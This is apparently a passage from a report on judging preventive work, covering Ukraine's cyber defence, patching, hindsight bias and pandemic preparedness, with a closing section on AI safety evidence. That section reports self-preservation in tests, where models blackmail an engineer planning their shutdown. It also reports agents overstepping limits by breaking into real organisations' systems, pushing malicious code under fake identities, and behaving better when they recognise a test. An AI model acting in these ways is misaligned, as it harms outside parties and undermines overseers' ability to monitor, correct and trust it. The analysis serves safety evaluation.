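An invented example shows why an evaluator needs to know about failed attacks too. Suppose experts expect 100 serious attacks, of which 30% will succeed. The attacker launches only 20, and a stronger defence cuts the success rate to 10%, so two attacks succeed instead of the expected 30. Without the stronger defence, six of the 20 would have succeeded, so it prevented four successes, not 28. The defence deserves more credit if the attacker launched fewer attacks because it looked strong, but an evaluator would need evidence about the attacker's plans to know that.

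The attacker can also switch to conventional weapons. Bateman found that Russian missiles and artillery hit many of the same kinds of target as Russian hackers, including power and communications, and did vastly more damage. If defenders keep hackers out of a substation and a missile destroys it a week later, the cyber defence has kept the power on for that week, and an evaluator would be wrong to count the whole outage as avoided.

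Individual cases offer firmer evidence. Ukrainian officials credit the joint effort with stopping Industroyer2, malicious software built to disrupt the electricity grid. Engineers could run it on a copy of the grid's control system, with and without the defences, to see what it would have done. It is also fairly easy to show the value of moving data abroad, because Russia bombed Ukrainian data centres. If a missile destroyed a server that had held an agency's only records, moving those records abroad beforehand prevented their loss.

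Later events showed that 2022 was too early to declare success. Beecroft had warned that Russia might need many months to prepare more damaging attacks. In December 2023 hackers cut off mobile and internet service for millions of customers of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest telecoms company, and at the end of 2024 an attack took the state registries offline. *Cyber Defense Assistance and Ukraine* (Rattray and Lee, 2025) describes the country's defences as still highly resilient. It also reports that recorded incidents rose by 19%, to 1,739, between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2024, though better detection could account for some of the increase.

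Donors have not found a good way to measure what their help achieved. Lin, Reyna and colleagues (2024) found in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Cyber Defense Assistance* that after two years no government or organisation had a deep understanding of how to measure this. They developed 33 indicators with help from the Cyber Defense Assistance Collaborative (CDAC), a group that coordinates aid from companies. A year later Rattray, who runs CDAC, and Lee wrote that it was still hard to get feedback on whether the aid had worked. They reported that CDAC had helped to deliver over $40 million of assistance, including more than 2,600 security tools, but these figures don't measure what the assistance prevented.

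Lin and colleagues argue that randomised trials need more control and stability than a war zone allows, which is true of a trial that withholds help from a power station under attack. But donors could draw lots when they have too few licences for a tool to supply every organisation with an equally urgent need, as a funder could for preparedness grants.

### Racing to patch what AI finds

AI systems can now find software flaws quickly, and organisations are racing to fix them before attackers exploit them. But updates meant to improve security can also cause outages, even when no attacker is involved. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update meant to help its software detect new methods of attack. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals.

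The number of flaws fixed is a poor measure of whether patching helps, because attackers would never have used most of them. Suppose a company installs 1,000 patches and one in 200 causes an outage costing £200,000, for a total of £1 million. If attackers would have used 2% of the flaws, doing £500,000 of damage each time, the patches prevent £10 million of harm. If they would have used only 0.1%, the patches prevent £500,000 and the company would have been better off without them. Whether patching helped therefore depends mainly on that percentage, which nobody can observe at a company that has patched everything.

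Decoy computers could help estimate it. Security teams already put machines on the internet to attract attackers and record what they do. If a team patched some decoys and left others unpatched, it could see which flaws attackers used and whether the patches stopped them. Decoys would miss attackers who recognise them or who target a specific organisation, so the estimate would probably be too low for a bank or an intelligence agency.

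The realistic alternative to patching immediately is often to patch a week or two later, after more testing. Large organisations usually install updates in stages anyway, so they could randomise the order among similar machines, then compare outages and break-ins on those patched on the first day and those patched on the tenth. Break-ins may be too rare for one company to detect a difference, so companies would have to pool their results, including outages they would prefer not to make public.

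Evaluators would also need to record when AI found each flaw, when the patch came out and when attackers first exploited the flaw. WannaCry struck about two months after Microsoft released its patch, so a hospital that spent ten days testing the patch before installing it would still have been safe. If attackers can now study a patch and exploit the flaw within hours, the same ten days could be disastrous. Because a patch can show attackers where to look, publishing fixes quickly may protect organisations that install them at once but expose those that can't. An evaluation would miss that harm if it followed only the organisations that patched quickly.

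## Judging the decision as well as the result

A hospital that plans to test a security patch for ten days may lose its computers to an attack on the ninth. Testing may still have been the right decision if attackers had never moved that fast before. Another hospital may install every patch untested and get through the year without an outage. As with the town council's flood barrier, a fair judgment depends on what the managers knew and what else they could have done. Experiments suggest that knowing the result easily distorts that judgment.

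### How knowing the outcome changes the verdict

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel short descriptions of little-known events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each description came with four possible outcomes. Some students read only this, while others also read a sentence stating which outcome had happened, though for most of them the sentence was false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the description.

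In one group of students, those who had not heard how the war ended gave the British a 34% chance of winning, while those who thought the British had won gave them 57%. Across all the events, learning an outcome raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

That need not be a mistake, because people can learn something from a result about the situation that produced it. But when Fischhoff told other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, the rise was still 9.2 points, and it was 8.7 points when he asked a third group to guess what uninformed students had said. So simply telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is unlikely to work.

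Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution from early defeats. Investigators reading thousands of old documents for an inquiry face the same problem. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear."

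The usual size of this effect is uncertain. More than 800 papers had dealt with hindsight bias by the time of Roese and Vohs's *Hindsight Bias* (2012), but attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, tested 890 people and found a clear average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists another failed attempt. A reviewer therefore can't correct for hindsight by subtracting a fixed amount, such as ten points, from every estimate.

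Outcome bias, a related error with more consistent evidence, is judging a decision by its result even when the result gives no new information about the decision. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. If the life expectancy of 70 applies to patients who survive, operating gives him an average of 13.8 more years instead of 10, so it is a reasonable gamble.

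Twenty students rated the physician's decision to operate on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the students knew the odds in both cases. Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points. Each student saw both versions of a case, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably made the effect smaller.

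*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people who each saw only one version, much as people running an inquiry see only one outcome. Ratings after success and failure now differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. The outcome affected even people who said outcomes should not count.

Results can help in judging a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that if a reviewer does not know what a decision-maker knew, a bad outcome is a fair clue to a bad decision. The clue becomes less useful as the reviewer learns more about what the decision-maker knew.

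### A good programme with nothing to show for it

An expected-value test asks what a programme was worth on the odds at the time. Suppose a disaster that would cost $2 billion has a 2% chance of occurring each year, and a programme would halve the loss. The programme is worth

$$0.02\times 0.5\times \$2\text{ billion}=\$20\text{ million a year}$$

Suppose a programme costs $12 million a year and would save $1 billion if a disaster with a 2% annual chance occurred. It is a good buy, because its expected saving is $20 million a year. But the chance of ten years without the disaster is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, in which case the programme will have cost $120 million and prevented no losses.

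The programme is worth its cost if the yearly chance of disaster is above 1.2%, so the verdict depends on whether 2% was a sound estimate. Ten years without a disaster are weak evidence on that question, because the chance of such a run is 82% if the true figure is 2% and 90% if it is 1%. It would take about 150 years without a disaster to reject the 2% estimate at the usual 5% significance level.

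A reviewer can learn more from how the planners arrived at the 2%, including whether they recorded it at the time and whether they based it on past disasters or a guess. The alternatives they considered also matter. Suppose a programme costing $3 million a year would have prevented a third of the loss, an expected saving of about $13 million a year. The planners then paid an extra $9 million a year for less than $7 million of extra protection. Their programme was better than nothing, but they should have chosen the cheaper one, whether or not the disaster happened.

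Forecasts of rare events are easier to check together than one at a time. If an agency gives each of 50 unrelated hazards a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year, it should expect about ten disasters in ten years. Ten disasters would be about seven times as likely with a true average chance of 2% as with one of 1%.

### Planning for influenza

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which can compel people to testify and hand over documents, devoted its first report to how well the country had prepared. In *Module 1 report*, its chair, Hallett (2024), concludes that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's only national pandemic strategy, from 2011, was written for influenza. The planners assumed that up to half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die, which is up to 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million. They also assumed that nobody could stop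 a new virus from spreading, so they planned more for coping with the deaths than for preventing them. Ministers virtually abandoned the strategy when COVID-19 arrived.

Preparing for influenza was reasonable in itself, since Hallett accepts that influenza was, and still is, the biggest predictable threat from a pathogen. She objects that it crowded out preparation for other diseases, and some of her best evidence dates from before the pandemic. In February 2016 health officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, in Exercise Alice. They agreed on 12 actions, including a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation and a briefing on South Korea's recent MERS outbreak, in which the authorities had quarantined about 17,000 people. The Department of Health never assigned the actions to anyone, and nobody finished the comparison or the briefing. Officials had identified the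 gap four years before COVID-19, so this criticism does not depend on hindsight.

Hallett is less convincing when she writes that the strategy's flaws "were there for everyone to see", because she also reports that in 2019 people in Britain and abroad widely believed the country was among the best prepared in the world. Either the flaws were less obvious than they look now, or hardly anyone was examining the strategy. George Osborne, who ran the Treasury from 2010 to 2016, told the inquiry that no one had thought lockdowns possible until China began one in 2020. A fair reviewer could blame the planners for neglecting quarantine and contact tracing, which officials had been discussing since the SARS outbreak of 2003, but judge them less harshly for not planning for lockdowns.

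### Exercise Cygnus and its unfinished lessons

In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of the seventh week of an influenza pandemic. The organisers concluded that the UK's plans and capacity were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and drew 22 detailed lessons. In June 2020, 14 were still incomplete. The board overseeing the work did not meet for a year from November 2018, while many officials were working on Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for a no-deal exit from the European Union.

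Moving those officials may have been reasonable. In the example above, losing a year of the programme's protection adds $20 million in expected damage, which could be worth accepting to deal with a more likely or more urgent threat. The arrival of a pandemic in 2020 does not prove that the decision was wrong. But this was not an isolated delay, which counts against the government, because an organisation that always puts urgent work first will be unprepared whenever a pandemic comes. Hallett thinks the work would have missed its 2018 deadline even without Yellowhammer, and an official told her that at least 32 emergencies since 2009 had forced changes in priorities.

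The delay also had some benefits. Ministers told the inquiry that the government had recruited about 15,000 people for Yellowhammer who could then work on the pandemic, and officials had learned more about the supply of medicines. An evaluator should subtract these gains from the harm the delay did.

Carrying out all 22 Cygnus lessons might have achieved less than the headlines implied. More capacity in social care could have saved lives in 2020. But in the exercise's scenario the virus had already spread widely, and nobody practised stopping it, so carrying out the lessons would probably not have given the country mass testing.

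People often describe all these problems as a failure to prepare, but an evaluator has to ask different questions about each:

| What went wrong | British example | What an evaluator needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The plan was wrong | The 2011 strategy had no plan for mass testing or quarantine | Did the planners have good reason to include them at the time? |
| Nobody carried out the plan | 14 of the 22 Cygnus lessons were incomplete | What would finishing them have changed, and what did staff do instead? |
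| People ignored the plan in the crisis | During Cygnus, participants relied on memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of the written plans | Would following the plan have worked better? |

The 2011 strategy could also appear in the last row, since ministers dropped it in 2020. Matt Hancock, then the health secretary, told the inquiry that it was "woefully inadequate". If he was right, dropping it was a good decision, and the mistake was keeping it for nine years.

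### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a series of pandemic exercises called Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019. In the scenario, a new influenza virus from China makes 110 million Americans ill and kills 586,000, according to the New York Times account in Political Wire's *Government Exercise Warned of Pandemic Last Year* (2020). The main exercise lasted four days in August and involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals.

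HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes serious gaps. HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no mechanism for giving tasks to other departments. It would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other supplies, and did not have the money. The country also lacked the factories or raw materials to make enough masks, syringes and drugs.

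HuffPost, citing the New York Times, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of these lessons. But the exercise report's covering memo is dated 9 December 2019, only weeks before doctors detected the first cluster of COVID-19 cases in Wuhan. Officials who took part already knew of the problems in August, and five months might have been enough to settle who was in charge, but not to build an industry. Britain had more than three years after Cygnus, so its failure to finish its list is much stronger evidence of neglect.

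People choose scenarios to test a system, not to forecast what will happen, so the scenario's close resemblance to COVID-19 does not by itself show that the planners had unusual foresight. To judge that, we would need to see every scenario they rehearsed, including those that never came true.

### What the inquiries leave out

Hallett writes that the UK would have been "far better prepared" if the government had acted on past exercises, and that some of the human and financial cost "may have been avoided". She does not estimate how much. The closest she comes to a comparison group is South Korea and Taiwan, which expanded their testing and isolation systems after earlier coronavirus outbreaks and responded quickly in 2020. As with the national scores, those countries differed from Britain in many other ways.

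She also argues that the pandemic's cost to the government, an estimated £376 billion, proves that spending on preparation is worthwhile. But preparation would have saved only part of that, and nobody knew when a pandemic would come. If better preparation would have cut the bill by 5%, or about £19 billion, and a pandemic of this kind had a 2% chance of happening each year, the expected saving would be £376 million a year, a thousandth of the total. That would still pay for a great deal of preparation, even before counting any lives saved, and a minister could use it to set a budget, unlike the £376 billion figure.

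After using its legal powers to find out which systems were missing, an inquiry could also ask modellers to estimate how the epidemic would have gone if, for example, mass testing had been available a month earlier. Hallett's later reports deal with testing, protective equipment and vaccines, for which such estimates would be easier to make than for preparedness as a whole.

The result alone is a poor guide to whether a country prepared well. Norway had few deaths by European standards during the coronavirus pandemic, and its coronavirus commission judged in April 2021 that the country had handled the pandemic well overall. But the commission also found that the authorities had not been prepared, even though they knew a pandemic was among the most likely and most damaging national crises. Anyone who looked only at the death toll might have recommended copying Norway's preparations.

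As Baron and Hershey note, governments seldom investigate when things go well. This can mislead investigators about the causes of disasters. Suppose 60% of government departments have unfinished safety recommendations. If disasters strike departments at random, investigators will find unfinished recommendations in about 60% of the cases they examine, and may blame the disaster on them each time. They can discover the error only by examining departments that had no disaster.

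Britain reviewed its response to swine flu, which turned out to be mild. Deirdre Hine, who led the 2010 review, called the response "proportionate and effective", but warned that a more severe pandemic would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner. Her warning is more useful to a later evaluator than one written after 2020, because she made it when there was little in the outcome to prompt it.

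### Keeping hindsight out of a review

Interviews are a poor way to find out what people expected. In early 1972 Fischhoff and a colleague, Ruth Beyth, asked people to forecast the results of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. When asked later to recall their forecasts, people overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. A reviewer therefore needs dated records of the probabilities and options that officials considered. Hallett recommends publishing each exercise's findings within three months and an action plan within six, and keeping them all in one archive.

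It also helps if some reviewers don't know the outcome. After a hospital fire, an outsider could give them the papers that managers saw before deciding on sprinklers, mixed with papers from similar hospitals that had no fire. The file should include everything from a fixed period, because someone who knows about the fire will tend to pick out the documents that pointed to it. When the event is too well known to hide, as with COVID-19, reviewers could examine the same department's plans for hazards that have not struck and see whether those have the same faults.

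Reviewers should count the warnings that proved false as well as those that came true. If one adviser gives a 90% chance of a pandemic every year for 20 years, another gives 5%, and one pandemic occurs, people will probably praise the first adviser for predicting it. The Brier score covers all 20 forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). The first adviser scores 0.77 and the second 0.05, and a lower score is better.

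Some warnings are too vague to score. In 2018 the World Health Organization added "Disease X" to its list of priority diseases to remind people that the next pandemic might come from an unknown pathogen. This was sensible advice, and COVID-19 fitted the description, but any other new disease would have too. The list also included coronaviruses, which was a more specific warning and deserves more credit.

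A false alarm is not necessarily a mistake. If responding to a warning costs $5 million and saves $200 million when the danger is real, responding is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 2.5%. A government that responded in all 20 of the second adviser's years would spend $100 million, $95 million of it on false alarms, but would save $200 million in the one year the danger was real. But Hallett points out that repeated false alarms make people cynical about later warnings. Even a real but mild emergency can have this effect, and she thinks swine flu gave British governments a false sense of security.

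### Votes for relief, not prevention

Hallett acknowledges that politicians may be tempted to focus on immediate problems instead of events that may never happen. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra found evidence of an electoral reason for this. American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, although the researchers estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

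Both findings come from observational data, so confounding could have distorted them. The title's description of voters as short-sighted is also disputable. Gailmard and Patty argued in *Preventing Prevention* (2019) that even rational voters may fail to reward prevention, because they can't easily tell whether it was needed. If they are right, better evidence about which programmes work could change how people vote, but it would have little effect on voters who simply don't think ahead.

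If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, a minister who expects to serve two years has a 96% chance of leaving office before it happens. Cutting the $12 million programme frees money for something voters will notice, and the blame for any later disaster will probably fall on a successor. Incentives can also favour spending too much, as Quiggin argued about Y2K, where managers faced a fixed date and more blame for a failure than for overspending. In both cases, people are responding to a public that judges them by results.

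Hallett recommends that governments report to their legislatures at least every three years, comparing the cost of accepting each major risk with the cost of reducing it and setting deadlines for the work. Voters and opposition parties could then criticise a bad decision before it led to a disaster. The UK government made its first annual statement on resilience in December 2023, but Hallett found that it had set no deadlines by which anyone could judge its performance.

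## What AI incidents and tests so far say about earlier safety work

No AI system has yet caused a disaster on the scale of a pandemic, so nobody can study one to find out what earlier safety work achieved. The available evidence comes from developers' direct tests of single safeguards, outside reviewers' assessment of one company's safety programme, and incidents in 2026 in which several AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step) got into real computer systems or attacked them during tests. This evidence is strongest for single safeguards and weakest for the wider field of training courses, research grants and advocacy.

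### Training the same model both ways

A developer can train one copy of an AI model with a safeguard and another without it, then give both the same test. This comparison resembles the tests before 2000 in which engineers set computer clocks forward, and developers can repeat it hundreds of times.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) ran many such tests at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They put models in fictional dilemmas where a model could protect itself or reach its goal by acting unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. The models' initial training came before Anthropic published these scenarios, so the models could not have read about the test. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over three scenarios.

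| Extra training | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 3% |
| Examples of an AI advising people who face ethical dilemmas | About zero |

The researchers then ran separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on advice improved the audit results, while training on dilemmas like those in the test did not. The advice training used only about a tenth as much text, and the AI in its examples never faced a dilemma of its own.

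If Anthropic had published only the test score, it could have claimed that explaining the reasons cut misbehaviour by 86%. That is correct for this test, but the effect elsewhere may have been close to zero, just as a pupil who has practised on the exam questions may know little else. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it.

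The same thing seems to have happened in a model that Anthropic released. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never used blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had broader training. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

With-and-without tests can also show which part of a safeguard matters. Claude produced the advice examples by drafting answers and then rewriting them to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. People who evaluated the Y2K repairs or pandemic plans could not repeat the event with one part of the preparation removed.

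### Publishing both results

If a developer publishes test results only with its safeguards on, readers can't tell how much the safeguards helped. Suppose two models each give dangerous help in 2% of tests with safeguards on, but without them the first would do so in 4% of tests and the second in 60%. The safeguards helped far more with the second model, and removing them from that model would be far more dangerous.

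For this reason, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should publish results from both before and after they add safeguards. The researchers, from the safety organisation FAR AI, found that most companies reported only one set. They point out that a model may look safe only because it lacks the knowledge to be dangerous, and that its safeguards might then fail on a more capable successor.

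Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models that are now old. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 answered 70–75% of questions on hazardous chemistry correctly. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests based on those questions, and o1 with under 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with under 15%, but it answered only 45% of the questions correctly, so its refusals were probably preventing less harm than o1's. Bowen's team had no access to versions without safeguards, so they had to compare different models, which can't isolate the effect of any one safeguard. They recommended that companies give government testers access to versions without safeguards.

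### Why a good test result may not last

A model may behave well because it recognises a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disagreed over whether the reason was better training or greater awareness of being tested.

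Test scores alone can't show whether training made a model safer. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 20% of tests and a new one in 1%. Training may have made the new model twenty times safer. But the new model would also score 1% if it recognised 95% of the tests and behaved perfectly in those, then misbehaved in 20% of the rest. In that case, its behaviour in real use might not have improved.

A model that never misbehaves in 1,000 independent test runs could still have a true misbehavior rate of about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, it would misbehave about 3,000 times in a million real tasks of the same kind.

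Later training may also undo a safeguard. Kutasov and colleagues found that some of their gains survived further training, but the further training they chose was the kind most likely to reduce misbehaviour anyway. In a separate project on automating safety research, Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations were only proxies for real-world behaviour and that it had not checked whether the gains would survive extensive training on other tasks.

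### Low risk, but for what reason?

A developer's safety programme combines many safeguards, including training, monitoring, secure computers and rules about what to release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic risk from the company's models was low in summer 2026. It argues separately that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) was unlikely, and that other safeguards would probably limit the harm if it occurred.

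METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to the safeguards or alignment training. It judged Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that the company's methods would have detected the risk if it had been higher.

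METR based this fairly light review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR's conclusions did not change during the company's review. Anthropic is unlikely to have pressed METR to give its safeguards less credit, so the veto is little reason to doubt this finding.

The source of the low risk matters, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of attempting something catastrophic, and alignment training halves that chance. An attempt by today's model would succeed 1 time in 1,000, while an attempt by a much more capable model would succeed half the time. Monitoring halves the chance of success in both cases.

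| Chance of catastrophe | Today's model | Much more capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Without the safety programme | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 |
| With it | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 80 |

The programme removes three-quarters of the risk from either model. But today's risk would be low even if the programme did nothing, so finding low risk is almost no evidence that the programme works. With the more capable model, it would remove 500 times as much risk, and the remaining risk would still be alarming.

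Limited capability can't keep the risk low indefinitely. It was already part of why METR agreed with Anthropic a year earlier, in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger that AI could greatly speed up research, including AI research. With extensive access to unpublished data, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

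A company could earn credit for its model's limited capability if it had deliberately held back. An evaluator would look for a dated decision to delay or cancel a stronger model for safety reasons, then check whether a competitor released something similar anyway. If the company did not yet know how to build a stronger model, its safety programme deserves no credit for the limited capability.

### How Anthropic found its incidents

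Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error left it connected. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models.

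Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) and disclosed them on 30 July 2026. The search missed the fourth, which dated from January. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed that the search had left out some tests with internet access. Although METR did not find the incident itself, its review deserves some credit, because without METR's involvement Anthropic might have found the incident much later or not at all.

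Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like, and unknown incidents could be harder to spot.

The searches took place after the models had finished, so they can't have limited the damage, but they did let Anthropic notify the affected organisations and correct its practices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in documents published with earlier models. Earlier testing had therefore identified the right problems, but knowing about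 them did not prevent the incidents, a failure similar to Britain's after Exercise Alice.

### What limited the AISI incident

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure what the models could do. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the challenge and targeted real people or organisations, with 19 such actions in total. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person reviewing it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

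The table compares what each safeguard did with the credit it can claim.

| Safeguard | What happened | Credit for limiting harm |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' cyber filters | AISI had switched them off | Cannot be judged |
| Monitoring built for the test | AISI had none | None |
| AISI's general security monitoring | Flagged unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour | Prevented any further actions in those runs |
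| Human code reviewer | Refused the malicious code | Probably prevented the most serious harm |
| A cautious member of the public | Opened suspicious code in an isolated environment | Probably kept it from damaging a computer |
| Isolation from AISI's other systems | No agent tried to break out | Unknown |

Ordinary caution by people outside the AI safety field deserves most of the credit. AISI acknowledged that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. Its monitoring stopped the activity only after up to three days. Ollie Whitehouse of the National Cyber Security Centre warned that relying on detection after an incident would not be enough (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). AISI is now adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test.

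The incident can't show whether the developers' filters work, because AISI had turned them off. To find out, testers could recreate the situation in a sealed simulation and run the same model with the filters on and off. Simulations can reproduce this kind of attack. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted similar unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

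It is also hard to estimate how likely the behaviour is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, a setup error also made the challenge look impossible to solve legitimately, though agents misbehaved in some runs without that error.

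AISI's testing was itself a form of preparation, and in this case it put outsiders at risk. An evaluator has to count that risk against the testing's benefits, as with the Y2K repairs that caused failures. The test also revealed deceptive behaviour that AISI had not expected, before the model could behave that way somewhere with fewer people watching. The discovery was probably worth the risk in hindsight, but AISI could have learned much of it without open internet access. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered that access quickly enough as the models improved.

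OpenAI had disclosed another case, in which its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Jungco's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, the agent involved also reached four other public services during the same test.

When records are missing, an evaluator may be unable to tell whether a safeguard worked or an intruder left no trace. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) describes a 48-hour examination of reports that OpenAI agents had targeted the Australian government and other organisations between March and September. The investigators, from the firm Asymmetric Security, used only public data. They found that agents had got into some staging environments, which are systems used to prepare websites before release. They could not rule out access to sensitive data because some records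 were erased or inaccessible.

### Training programmes without comparison groups

Much AI safety funding goes to training people in the hope that they will later reduce the risk. Holton and Yagudin assessed AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into research teams with a mentor for a few weeks. The researchers disclosed that the camp's organisers had commissioned the assessment from Arb Research, whose directors had attended the camp.

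Holton and Yagudin looked up the careers of 101 past participants. Of these, 21 had published their first research on AI or AI safety since the camp, not counting their camp projects. After removing people who already had research experience in AI or related fields, Holton and Yagudin judged that the camp had plausibly changed the careers of eight. Their survey of participants got 24 replies, from about a tenth of everyone who had attended. Four respondents called the camp pivotal in starting their safety research. That is 17% of those who replied, but only 1.6% of all participants if the camp was pivotal for nobody else.

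Holton and Yagudin settled on a rate of 5–10%. With about 100 participants a year and an annual budget of $60,000 to $300,000, each new researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000. Their middle estimates were $12,000 and $30,000.

Looking participants up was a sensible way to avoid relying on the few who answered the survey. But nobody tracked similar people who did not attend, and Holton and Yagudin warn that the camp attracts people already interested in the subject. Suppose the camp costs $180,000 a year and eight of its 100 participants become researchers. It appears to cost $22,500 per researcher, but if five of the eight would have become researchers anyway, it costs $60,000 per additional researcher.

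The camp still published more than most such programmes. An evaluation specialist who audited 17 AI safety talent programmes in 2026 found that none had published results for a comparison group or followed up rejected applicants. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had set its measures of success before a course began. In a survey by one of the best-known programmes, 30% of former participants said they would have taken part without a stipend. People with that much motivation might well have entered the field without the programme.

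Most of these programmes score their applicants and reject a large majority, so they could compare people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed. Each course is small, often with 60 places or fewer, so several programmes would need to pool their results. The head of one programme objected to choosing participants by lot because there may be little time before very powerful AI arrives, and he wanted every group to be as strong as possible. That is a reasonable concern about a randomised trial, but comparing past applicants would not change who gets a place. He also said the field's main funder had evaluated his programme in detail, but the funder has not published those evaluations, so outsiders can't check whether they included a comparison group.

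Even a good comparison of careers would not show whether a graduate took a job that an equally good researcher would otherwise have filled, in which case the field gained nothing from that hire. It also would not show whether the graduates' work was useful, and more researchers reduce risk only if their work is useful. Holton and Yagudin assumed that more safety research is good and could not measure its quality.

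### Research grants

Funders of safety research face much the same problem as funders of the science behind the mRNA vaccines. In February 2026 AISI announced the first 60 projects in its £27 million Alignment Project. If one of them produces a new safeguard, a with-and-without test can show whether it works, but not whether someone else would have invented it. AI companies have commercial reasons to develop many safeguards themselves, since few customers want an assistant that might blackmail them. The likely effect of a grant is therefore often to bring a discovery forward, and its value depends on how many dangerous models would have appeared in the meantime.

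### Does a correct forecast show that the work helped?

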